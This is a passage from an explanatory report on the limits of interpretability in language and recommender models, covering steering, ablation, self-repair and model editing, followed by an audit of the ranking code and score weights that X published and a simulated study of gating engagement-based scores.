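Language models sometimes write a minus sign in place of a plus in the middle of a long calculation and do everything else correctly. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) found a direction in the late layers of several models that pushes towards the minus sign. Subtracting it in Llama-3.3-70B changed the wrong sign in 13 of 14 new errors in integration by parts, while subtracting random directions of the same size changed 1 of 923 cases across all the models. But it also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs in another task, and none of 72 correct plus signs, so the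 direction represents minus signs in general, whether or not they are mistakes. A recommender might similarly have one direction for body image, and an operator who turned it down would hide recovery stories along with crash diets.

Not every behaviour has a compact location in a model, so researchers have to check case by case. Earlier work traced language models' refusal of harmful requests to a single direction in their activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes this, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in models that reason in writing, refusal also depends partly on the written reasoning. Results can differ even between closely related tasks. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), removing one attention link eliminated 94 per cent of the studied effect in one task, but in a closely related task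 no single component accounted for more than 24 per cent. Superposition also makes it harder to change one behaviour without affecting others.

#### Effects do not add up

Units A and B show that effects need not add up, but not how often this happens in practice. Yavuz tested this in three language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. He used questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar, and overwrote twelve neurons with their values from the first step alone, which usually made the models answer "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. The sums of the neurons' individual effects accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets, although the subsets' actual effects were about a fifth smaller than these sums. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted noticeably. These results are encouraging for localisation, but they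 come from small models and from neurons selected for their strong effects.

Even so, in 17 of the 28 cases where the twelve neurons changed the answer, either of two groups with no neurons in common could change it alone. The answer changes only when the correct one loses its lead, and different groups of neurons can have a large enough combined effect to cause that. A feed has a similar threshold. Suppose a body-image video scores 0.05 without units A and B, and each unit independently adds 0.12, for a total of 0.29. If a video needs 0.15 to enter the feed, removing one unit leaves 0.17 and the video still appears, so either unit seems to be enough. If better competing videos raise the threshold to 0.20, removing either unit hides the video, so both seem necessary, even though the network has not changed. An engineer who can see the scores would find two independent effects, but an outsider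 who sees only the feed would find an interaction that depends on the day's other videos.

#### Components back each other up

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out one attention layer of a language model, another layer increased its effect to compensate. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, knocking out a unit that adds 0.20 to a prediction would lower the prediction by only 0.06. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation in models of many families and sizes, but it was imperfect and varied a lot between inputs, sometimes overshooting.

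Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing steps in at all. On their account, some later components always pull against the signal. If the signal is worth 2 and such a counterweight takes off 0.5, then removing the signal removes the opposition too, and the output falls by 1.5. It looks as though something rescued the missing 0.5. They write the contribution of a later component as

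E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal (1 in a normal run, 0 when removed, −1 when reversed), and a negative γ marks a counterweight. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others to within about 9 per cent of the range. The size of γ also correlated with how the parameters connect the two components, so an engineer may get some warning of compensation before removing anything. The researchers had chosen components whose output favours words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

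Redundancy can make an intervention ineffective. In Phi-4, about fifteen late layers push towards the written sign. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the activity of the fifteen most important layers with averages, the sign's lead changed by only 1.34, compared with a typical lead of 17.8.

#### Parameters keep changing

X trains Phoenix continuously, so a location that an engineer finds in March may be gone by June. Locations in embeddings are also unreliable because rotating all the embeddings together leaves their dot products unchanged. In the earlier example, the user at (0.8, 0.6) and the post at (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.96. Rotating both by a quarter circle gives (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose dot product is also 0.96. Two retrieval models can therefore make identical recommendations even if every entry of their embeddings differs. A finding such as "the seventeenth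 number detects body image" cannot be assumed to hold for a model trained from scratch.

Researchers can instead identify components by what they do. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) defends this approach with a case study of a simple kind of attention head in models that differ in size or random starting point. Locations can also survive further training. Agarwal and colleagues found that a layer in Qwen that pushes towards minus already did so before the model was trained to follow instructions. Continuous training also starts from the existing parameters, so locations in Phoenix may shift gradually, but an operator would need to repeat the test on successive copies to know. To investigate past harm, the operator must have kept the copy that was running at the time.

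### Locating a behaviour and editing it

People usually look for a behaviour's location to change it, and treat a successful change as proof that they had the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activity in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Separately, they used the ROME method to rewrite one layer's parameters so that the model gave a chosen false answer.

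"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested whether edits to a language model work best where restoring the activity brings back most of the answer. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to 94.8. Even when the editing task was redesigned to resemble the tracing, location added at most 3.2 percentage points. The paper suggests that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. The model is old and the facts are short English sentences, but later work has made the problem look worse.

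*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful edit may not reveal where a behaviour is located, even when it works better than the same edit elsewhere. Adjusting 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B was already known to make its answers more truthful, and the same adjustment at 16 random heads did much less. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads did as well as the selected ones. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads could each match an adjustment to the whole model. An optimised edit can make a part do something it never did before, whereas an ablation removes what the part contributes. So even if Bier's claim that boosting replies from friends cut ragebait on X is true, it does not show that the reply predictor caused the ragebait.

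Locating a behaviour does not guarantee control over it. Agarwal and colleagues found in five models and two tasks that 70 to 100 per cent of sign errors became strongest in the last quarter of the layers, yet subtracting the minus direction changed between 4 and 93 per cent of new errors. Phi-4 had the most sharply located errors and was the hardest to change, as they had predicted. However, the last quarter of the layers is a coarse location, and a finer one might have predicted control better.

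Locating a behaviour does sometimes help. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning of AI agents on human corrections with fine-tuning confined to the layers the researchers had located. The confined version did better in all three runs on Qwen, but failed on Gemma, Nemo, OLMo-3 and Phi-4.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A behaviour may also have several explanations that all pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It might compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which are different algorithms that give the same answers.

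They tried to explain the network in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and then asked what the units in each circuit compute. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or some 45,500 in all. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that responded to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total. Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other.

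Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the other method. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks, which is mildly encouraging for recommenders that share a network among many prediction heads. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should explain why.

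Arguably, having two explanations doesn't matter if both predict what the network will do and show how to change it, since an operator who wants fewer body-image videos can use either. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. It suits engineering better than questions of responsibility, where it matters whether the videos come from the way the network uses a teenager's history or from its tendency to favour popular creators.

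The explanations may also differ less than they seem to. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Their connections differed, but a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance in all but the smallest model. Swapping internal activity between the conditions made no reliable difference. The same tests did detect a difference in six other models, which the team had trained to use different parts for two rules.

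Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more discouraging result by varying the method of analysis instead of the words. He applied 15,840 combinations of defensible settings to GPT-2 small, an old language model, to explain how it picks the right name at the end of a sentence. Of these, 7,561 produced an explanation, and two explanations chosen at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common explanation, 41.1 per cent of the total, placed the behaviour in early layers, while the second most common, 28.5 per cent, placed it in late ones. The circuits they identified also behaved differently, so they were not the same mechanism described in different ways. Circuits did agree more than random ones of the same size, so the results were not pure chance. Mahale proposes that an explanation should count as audit evidence only if a large majority of defensible analyses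 produce it, at least 80 per cent on his loosest standard. His study covers one model and one task, but this standard is reasonable for any platform that tells a regulator where a harmful behaviour comes from.

The evidence a claim needs also depends on its wording. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that a single example can establish that some small circuit is enough for a behaviour, but showing that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out every smaller one. In the network where either body-image unit suffices, one experiment can show that unit A produces the effect by itself. Showing that only A can do so would also require testing B and any other group of units that might.

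## What can be read from X's published code

Some of a recommender's behaviour comes from rules that engineers wrote, and an outsider can locate that behaviour by finding the rule in the code. For example, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August 2026 version of X's code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations and treats posts by authors the user follows differently. A comment above the filter quotes the Brazilian statute, so a reader can find both the rule that kept such a post from strangers and X's reason for it.

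Most questions about X's feed are harder to answer from its published code. X is still the best test of what source code reveals because, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), it is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation algorithm.

### Six releases

Twitter published its first code on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk promised that anyone interested could work out, with reasonable accuracy, what users would probably see. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Bekavac and Mayer cite an early analysis by Messing, who found relative score weights in a companion repository. With a like set at 1, an ordinary reply had a weight of 27, and a reply that drew a reaction from the post's author had a weight of 150. But key parameters,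 the sets of input signals and the trained models were missing or abstracted. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that publishing the algorithm without the data was mostly "smoke and mirrors", because the choice of posts depends on both.

X updated this repository in July 2023 and September 2025, so Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* is wrong to say that X never updated it. But two updates in two and a half years are few for a system that Musk had said would change every 24 to 48 hours. The 2025 update was a single change that added 65,319 lines, removed 3,195, and built Grok into moderation, annotation and ranking.

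In January 2026, X started over with a new repository built around Phoenix. In May, it added a small trained Phoenix model that anyone can run, the code that places advertisements, and Grox, a service that sorts posts into categories and looks for spam and rule-breaking. The documentation still gave the scoring formula without any numbers.

X supplied the numbers on 13 August. Antipov reports that X also released the code for training and serving Phoenix, SimClusters, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the visibility filters with a list of their labels. X included synthetic data and reduced configurations so that outsiders can experiment without its internal infrastructure. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carries TechCrunch's report, says the codebase is now roughly 10 to 15 times its previous size.

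### The score weights of August 2026

The values below come from people who read the August code. Antipov's figures, after rounding, match those that Social Media Today took from a Business Insider reporter's reading. The value for viewing time comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

| Predicted action | Score weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
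| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Open an external link | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

On 14 August, X's engineers added a comment to the code to explain the large negative weights. The predicted probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If the like predictions across many posts add up to 1, the report predictions add up to less than 0.001. The like term then adds 0.5 and the report term subtracts less than 0.234, so predicted reports lower the average post's score by less than half of what predicted likes add. A post with an unusually high predicted chance of a report can still lose far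 more.

In the same comment, X's engineers wrote that a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reporting, and that it counts for ranking only if the post reached that person in the home feed. A group that opens a post from a link in a chat and reports it together should therefore have little effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that mass reports might still affect training, moderation or other systems outside the formula.

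Published weights also let outsiders check executives' claims. Bier, for instance, spoke of a fifteenfold boost to the reply predictor for posts by friends. As the blog reads the August code, the boost adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 for original posts by mutual follows, which makes the weight 20, or four times as large. Bier may have confused a bonus with a multiplier, or X may have changed the setting since.

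### Tracing decisions backwards

Bekavac and Mayer's audit predates the August release and covers the repository of September 2025. They left out the new repository because they had begun before it appeared and because X's help pages still referred to the old one. Their findings therefore apply to the published code of an earlier system, not to what X was running. Their method can still be reused, and such methods are rare. They cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly, and that one looked at news apps.

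The 2025 repository has roughly 615,000 lines, so reading it from beginning to end was not practical. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the feed:

1. From X's help pages and posts by its staff, they listed the components that X described as live or recently changed, such as Grok and the verification tiers. They used these statements only to decide where to look.
2. They started at the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each component on the list.
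3. They checked whether the pipeline that serves the feed can reach the component, and set aside anything it cannot reach.
4. They traced every signal that a component uses back to its origin, until the trail ended inside the repository or left it.
5. They classified each component by how much an outsider can see of it, and recorded every point where the trail left the repository as a dead end.

They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and follow references, and verified each claim against the archived code themselves.

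Their classification has four classes. A component is fully inspectable if both its logic and its values are in the repository. One example is the TweepCred formula, which turns an author's raw PageRank r into a reputation score:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln r, rounded and kept between 0 and 100

An author with r = 0.001 gets a score of 130 − 35.99, or 94, before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than they have followers.

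A component is parameter-dependent if its logic is public but X sets the values elsewhere. The 2025 code multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75 by default, but X can override this value in production. A component is interface-only if outsiders can see the call to a service and the signals it returns, but not how the service produces them. One example is the component that attaches Grok's judgements to a post. An opaque component appears in the code only as a name, such as the internal table of "evergreen" posts that X selects for extra routes into retrieval.

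### One reply on its way to the feed

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes by tracing how X would score a reply from an author with a paid blue checkmark for someone who does not follow that author.

The tweet-mixer component finds the reply by merging about 35 sources of posts from outside the user's network. Configuration values determine which sources run and how much each contributes, so this step is parameter-dependent. Several of the sources query external indexes that outsiders cannot inspect. The reply must then be less than 48 hours old, not a duplicate and not already seen. X wrote these rules into the code, so they are fully inspectable.

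Next, the system collects information about the reply, including the author's checkmark, a similarity score between the user and the post and, if X has switched the Grok layer on, Grok's annotations. All of this comes from external services and is interface-only. The ranking model, Navi, is also interface-only. It estimates fifteen probabilities from a record that includes the checkmark. The scoring formula combines these probabilities using score weights that X sets outside the code. It then multiplies the result by 0.75 because the user does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. A base score of 0.16 becomes 0.16 × 0.5625 = 0.09, which is lower than an original post by a followed author would get with a base score of 0.10.

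If X has enabled them, four filters then remove posts that Grok has marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The filters are easy to read, but the labels come from outside. Finally, the system mixes the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements, at positions fixed in the code. One module, a video carousel, draws on a product whose code X did not publish.

The published code shows the route a post takes and the exact rule at a few points along it, but not the probabilities or score weights, which decide most of the order of posts. Details also change between releases. In the August 2026 code, a stranger's reply appears to lose 25 per cent only once, judging by the description in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

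### Thirteen dead ends and 36 false ones

Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen dead ends on the path that serves the feed. Most concern the ranking models, Grok's labels, or lists and settings that X keeps elsewhere. The clearest example is the scoring formula, whose thirty weights all default to 0.0 in the 2025 code. With those defaults, every post's weighted sum would be zero, so X must have used other values in production.

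The code does set a range for each of the thirty score weights. For 22 of them, the range is −10,000 to 10,000, so an auditor could not tell from it whether X was rewarding or punishing the action. Three weights, including the one for reports, can only be zero or negative. The remaining five, which concern viewing time, can only be zero or positive. The code also has an option, off by default, to multiply a user's score weights by a random factor that changes each day. If X used it, even a complete list of the weights would not give the exact values applied to any particular user.

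The 2025 update rebuilt the feed around one main pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. Those old files use 36 parameters that the 2025 code doesn't define, including 17 engagement weights, a rule that lets verified authors bypass a filter, and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. The main pipeline never reaches these files, and X had published all 36 parameters with their default values in July 2023. An auditor who didn't check reachability could easily have mistaken the parameters for undisclosed settings and reported that X was using them to suppress competitors. Bekavac and Mayer admit that they would have made such mistakes without this check.

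### The political label

One of the thirteen annotations in the Grok layer is a post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label "only for metrics tracking". The audit supports this for the published code, where no filter, ranking input or multiplier uses the label. However, the system can log how many left, right and neutral posts it served in each request, along with the user's identity. This logging is off by default. The code does not show whether X turned it on or whether any unpublished service reads the label.

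A label used only for measurement can still influence recommendations indirectly. Messing, writing for New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), discussed similar statistics in the 2023 release. These measured how often the system served posts from particular groups of users. If engineers consult such figures when deciding which changes to launch, they may reject one that upsets the partisan balance, even though the ranking code never refers to politics. Twitter deleted the 2023 statistics code from the repository soon after publishing it.

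To answer this question for the 2025 system, Bekavac and Mayer would need the production settings, the instructions and definitions behind the label, and a record of which systems read the logs.

### Paid verification

X's paid Premium subscription comes with a blue checkmark, and in the March 2023 code it also gave subscribers more reach. The system multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Because these multipliers apply to scores rather than views, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that the gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post. For example, a post that is already first in the feed gains no views, while one just below the cut-off gets all its views because of the multiplier.

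By 2025 these multipliers had disappeared or were in files that the main pipeline could not reach. Verification still entered the system in less direct ways. The ranking model received it as an input, along with a reputation score whose calculation gave verified accounts the largest starting value. The user's own Premium status went to the configuration system that sets ranking parameters. The push notification service still called a 2023 component that puts posts from verified authors first by default.

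A model input can raise a score, lower it or have no effect, depending on the trained parameters. Bekavac and Mayer therefore ask for scores of matched posts with verification switched on and off. Locating a behaviour requires this kind of causal test, and only X can run it or let others do so. Even this test may be inconclusive for the newer design. According to X's May documentation, the system fetches the author's verification status for each candidate, though it may need this only to display the checkmark. Phoenix also has an embedding for each author, so even without the checkmark as an input, it could learn that posts by certain verified authors attract reactions.

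### What the August release closes

The table compares the thirteen dead ends of the 2025 repository with the 2026 releases. It relies on X's documentation, accounts by Antipov and Business Standard, and an anonymous guide called *What's missing*, the weakest of these sources. An item marked "No reader reports it" may still be present, though X may have dropped some of these components when it rewrote the system.

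| Missing from the 2025 repository | After August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navi ranking model, its inputs and parameters | Superseded, since Phoenix now ranks posts |
| Phoenix model and the definitions of its engagement types | Partly closed: code for training and serving, but no live parameters |
| Services and switch for SimClusters similarity scores | Partly closed: X published SimClusters code |
| Settings and data for the reputation score | No reader reports it |
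| Grok's prompts and model, and the code that stores its annotations | Mostly open: Grox code since May, without the prompts |
| Definitions of Grok's labels, including political inclination | Partly closed: names of visibility labels, but not what triggers them |
| Identifiers of Grok's topic categories | No reader reports it |
| Source of the table of evergreen posts | No reader reports it |
| Source of the evergreen video index | No reader reports it |
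| Source of the gold, grey and legacy verification flags | No reader reports it |
| Video product behind the carousel | No reader reports it |
| Production values of the thirty score weights | Closed, with a new and longer list |
| Switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging | Partly closed: Phoenix is on, but some settings depend on experiment groups |

Only one of the thirteen is fully closed, but it is important. Bekavac and Mayer listed three kinds of question that the 2025 code left open. The August weights largely settle which behaviour X rewards, but how much verification counts in ranking and how Grok's classifications affect moderation remain open.

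The August release has its own gaps. *What's missing* lists the advertising auction, the server that runs live retrieval, the method for building a user's history, and several severity thresholds that X replaced with the placeholder 9.99.

### X's case and its critics

X wants people to be able to find out for themselves whether the platform limits their reach and why they see particular posts, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker and the scoring code themselves, and that X's engineers will consider improvements from the public. X also let outside specialists in recommender systems review the code before the August release, but Business Standard's report doesn't name them or give their conclusions.

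X has a reasonable defence for some of the gaps. It keeps the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations private so that spammers cannot learn how to get around them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that security and trade secrets limit what any large platform will publish, but they object that outsiders cannot judge whether a particular omission is justified, and that X, the company under audit, decides what auditors can examine.

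The researchers Engadget consulted after the January release were harsher and did not think it offered useful transparency. The score weights address part of that criticism. Besides the values used in production, Bekavac and Mayer ask for documentation of Grok's prompts and error rates for each label, a list of which code is live, and releases that keep pace with the running system. X has said it plans regular updates.

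### What complete code would leave open

The small Phoenix model from May comes close to what we would have if X published everything, because both its code and its parameters are public. It should count as fully inspectable by Bekavac and Mayer's definition, but reading its parameters does not reveal whether it favours angry posts. Finding that out takes an experiment with matched posts.

Their classes work well for a formula like the one for reputation, where a reader can learn most of what matters from the logic, but less well for neural networks. The production version of Phoenix has moved from interface-only to parameter-dependent because its architecture is public while its live parameters are secret. This is a smaller improvement than the change of class suggests, since the same architecture could learn to favour quarrels or recipes, depending on the parameters.

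Labels from a language model raise a different problem, because the published code doesn't define them. The 2025 code contains filters that act on labels such as "spam", and scores for "slop" and low quality, but Grok decides which posts get them. A label's name is poor evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer mention files from Meta's AI agent Muse, posted online by a third party, in which a "safety blocklist" includes the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. The August release has similar gaps. Antipov describes a label for emergency use that puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed, but we don't know what counts as an emergency.

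Publishing Grok's prompts and parameters would not fully solve this either, because a language model may judge the same post differently on a second run. The 2025 system stored Grok's annotations once per post, so an auditor investigating why a post disappeared would need the stored annotations.

Finally, outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. This applies to every finding above, including the August score weights, which X can change at any time. The Under the Hood tool, which X began testing in August, offers only a limited check. Eligible users can download summary figures for the labels X applied to their accounts and posts over the past month, but these figures also come from X.

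X could allow a stronger check by letting users download the predictions behind their own feeds. Users could multiply these by the published score weights, apply the published corrections and compare the resulting order with the one they were shown. A different order would show that some other rule affected the ranking. If the orders matched, this would support the published formula but would not show why the network made those predictions.

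## How the scoring formula can produce harm

A harmful pattern that came from the scoring formula would be much easier to locate than one spread across a network, because an engineer could test whether the formula caused it by changing a few lines of code.

Li and Gao (2026) argue in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that posts linking to unreliable news sites get more exposure on X than they should. They attribute this to the way the formula adds up predicted reactions, and not to the network or the particular score weights.

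### How likes make up for missing replies

Li and Gao divide reactions by effort. A like or a repost takes one click, and people often repost without reading, whereas a reply or a quote requires the user to write something. Following psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, they treat likes and reposts as quick reactions and replies and quotes as considered ones. Their version of X's 2023 formula is

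S = 13.5 × P(reply) + 2 × P(quote) + 1 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like)

Twitter published the score weights for replies, reposts and likes, but not for quotes, so Li and Gao chose the weight of 2 for quotes. In a weighted sum like this, a predicted like can always replace 1/27 of a predicted reply (0.5/13.5), however few replies the network expects. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. They also prove that any smooth scoring rule with fixed exchange rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so a search through possible score weights covers all such rules.

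This substitution helps unreliable sources only if they draw a larger share of quick reactions, as they do in Li and Gao's data. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of replies, reposts and quotes for posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4 per cent for posts linking to high-credibility sites.

Their remedy is a gate that shrinks a post's score if the network expects few considered reactions. Let R be the part of the sum that comes from replies and quotes, 13.5 × P(reply) + 2 × P(quote). Then

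gated score = S × 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/s))

The threshold θ is the value of a post's R at which the multiplier equals 0.5, and s sets how abruptly the multiplier rises around that value. The multiplier is close to 0 when R is far below θ and close to 1 when R is far above it. In the main test, θ is 1 and s is 0.5.

Suppose one post has a shocking headline that people repost without comment, and another asks a question about a local ballot measure.

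| | Headline post | Question post |
|---|---|---|
| P(reply) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| P(quote) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| P(repost) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| P(like) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| R, from replies and quotes | 0.31 | 0.715 |
| From reposts and likes | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Weighted sum S | 0.91 | 0.815 |
| Multiplier | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Gated score | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The weighted sum ranks the headline post first because its likes and reposts make up for the missing replies, whereas the gate ranks the question post first.

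### Rebuilding the 2023 ranker

Nobody outside X can experiment on the live formula, so Li and Gao built a simulation. They used a public collection of 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, from May to November of that year. They labelled a post low-credibility if the news sites it linked to were on a list of unreliable outlets, and high-credibility if the sites were on a list of mainstream outlets. Only 2.2 per cent of posts received either label.

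Li and Gao then trained a ranking network of the same design as Twitter's. It uses 18 properties of the post, its author and the time of posting to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. The simulation shows each post to a number of users in proportion to its score, and a post with the median score is shown about 101 times. It then draws the number of each reaction at random, using the predicted probabilities. They set three values so that the simulated replies matched the real ones, and kept those values fixed while they changed the scoring rule.

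The simulation reproduced several features of the real data. The average post drew 8.88 replies in the simulation and 8.20 in the real data, a difference that could be due to chance. Among labelled original posts, the average low-credibility post got 0.37 times as much exposure as the average high-credibility post in the simulation, and 0.33 times as much according to X's own view counts.

### The gap under each rule

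For the main test, Li and Gao took 2,500 posts of each kind and simulated every scoring rule 100 times. They measured the credibility gap, which is the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts. A negative change means low-credibility posts lost exposure relative to high-credibility ones. They also measured the gap in cascade size, the amount of engagement that followed.

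Besides the threshold, they tried two other rules that make the effect of quick reactions on the score depend on considered ones. The multiplicative rule is R × (1 + F), where F is the part of the sum from likes and reposts. The ratio correction divides S by 1 + F/R, with a small constant added to R to avoid division by zero. As a control, they kept the plain sum but halved the score weight for replies.

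| Scoring rule | Change in exposure gap | Change in cascade-size gap |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −37.83 | −8.64 |
| Multiplicative | −16.14 | −3.79 |
| Ratio correction | −2.63 | −0.76 |
| Plain sum, reply weight halved | +1.52 | +0.54 |

The control was almost certain to fail, because low-credibility posts get fewer replies and so lose the least when replies count for less. Li and Gao therefore tried 2,083 other sets of score weights. Of these, 74.3 per cent moved the gap in the wrong direction, and only 1 per cent had at least half the effect of the threshold. Counting only replies and quotes had 6.9 per cent of the threshold's effect.

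The network's predictions help to explain why removing the quick reactions changed little. For the low-credibility posts in the matched comparison, it predicted average probabilities of 0.238 for a reply, 0.103 for a quote, 0.323 for a repost and 0.485 for a like. After weighting, replies and quotes contribute about 3.42 to the sum, and reposts and likes only 0.57. The 2023 formula therefore already favoured replies heavily, and most alternative score weights probably made replies count for less.

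The best set of score weights reached 74.6 per cent of the threshold's effect, but it ranked posts on quotes alone. When Li and Gao required the order of posts to stay very close to the original, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95, the best result fell to 24.3 per cent. With a minimum correlation of 0.90, the best result was 64 per cent, so a platform willing to reorder its feed moderately could get much of the benefit from score weights.

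### How much the gate achieves

Li and Gao say that the gate, which requires replies, narrows the gap. But low-credibility posts already got less exposure than reliable news, and the gate would reduce their exposure further. The simulation therefore does not show misinformation getting more exposure than reliable news on X.

The change is also smaller than it appears in the table. When total exposure is the same under both rules, the threshold cuts the low-credibility share by 5.0 per cent and raises the high-credibility share by 3.9 per cent. These figures balance if low-credibility posts started with about 44 per cent of exposure, so the threshold reduces their share to about 42 per cent.

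The larger numbers arise partly because the gate widens the differences between scores. A much-discussed post with R = 3 and S = 3.5 has about 4 times the headline post's weighted sum but 19 times its gated score. Exposure in the simulation is proportional to score, so any rule that widens differences in score will favour the group that scores higher on average. With θ at 2 and a steeper gate, the gap changed by −2,189. Li and Gao attribute this to the few posts that pass the gate receiving most of the exposure.

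They also tested a placebo gate that opens for predicted likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. It moved the gap by 12.1 less than the real gate did, which implies a change of about −25.7, or two thirds of the real gate's effect. The mix of reactions matters, because the placebo promoted posts that relied on quick reactions while the real gate demoted them. But most of the change in the gap seems to come from high-credibility posts having higher predictions of every kind.

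The ratio correction, one of the three rules that Li and Gao credit to changing the formula's form, in effect only changes its score weights. S equals R + F, so dividing S by 1 + F/R gives back R (apart from the small constant), which is the weighted sum with the score weights for likes and reposts set to zero. The results agree, since 2.63 is about 7 per cent of 37.83, and 7 per cent is the share that Li and Gao report for counting only replies and quotes.

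It is also unclear how much users would notice. The gate and the plain sum produced the same top tenth of posts, and 99.3 per cent of the top fifth was the same. Li and Gao treat this as an advantage, because the gate leaves the most engaging posts in place. But Twitter selected about 1,500 candidates for each request, and a user sees only a small fraction of them. If the top of each user's own ranking is equally stable, the gate would mostly rearrange posts that users never reach. The simulation does not test this, because it ranks all posts together instead of building a feed for each user.

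### A different network and newer score weights

Li and Gao repeated the analysis in 46 variations, changing which reactions counted as considered, the random starting point of training, the week of data, the number of simulated users, the amount of training data and the network design. They also tried 23 settings of the new rules. Every result pointed the same way, although the checks overlap a good deal. Twenty of the 46 combine four ways of classifying reactions with five retrainings, and the three user population sizes give identical results because the simulation does not depend on how many users it samples.

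One variation replaced the network with a small transformer, the type of model that X now uses. The multiplicative rule lowered the gap in average scores by 0.427, compared with 0.354 for the original network, and halving the reply weight raised it by 0.301. This eases concern about the choice of network, but Li and Gao don't report the same test for the threshold they recommend. Phoenix also learns from each user's past actions, which the election data do not contain.

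They also tried the score weights that X released in August 2026, which lower the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 and set the quote weight to 5. The gap changed by +0.8 (standard error 0.71), which is not a clear effect, and the order of posts hardly changed. This check covers only four of the roughly sixty predictions that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts in the current formula, and omits reports and link copying, among others.

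The 2023 version has the same omission. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. If posts from unreliable sites attract more reports, the real formula may have lowered their scores, which the rebuilt one cannot do. Twitter's real ranker also had about 48 million parameters, thousands of input signals and ten outputs. Platforms adjust score weights often, so these may have changed before 2024.

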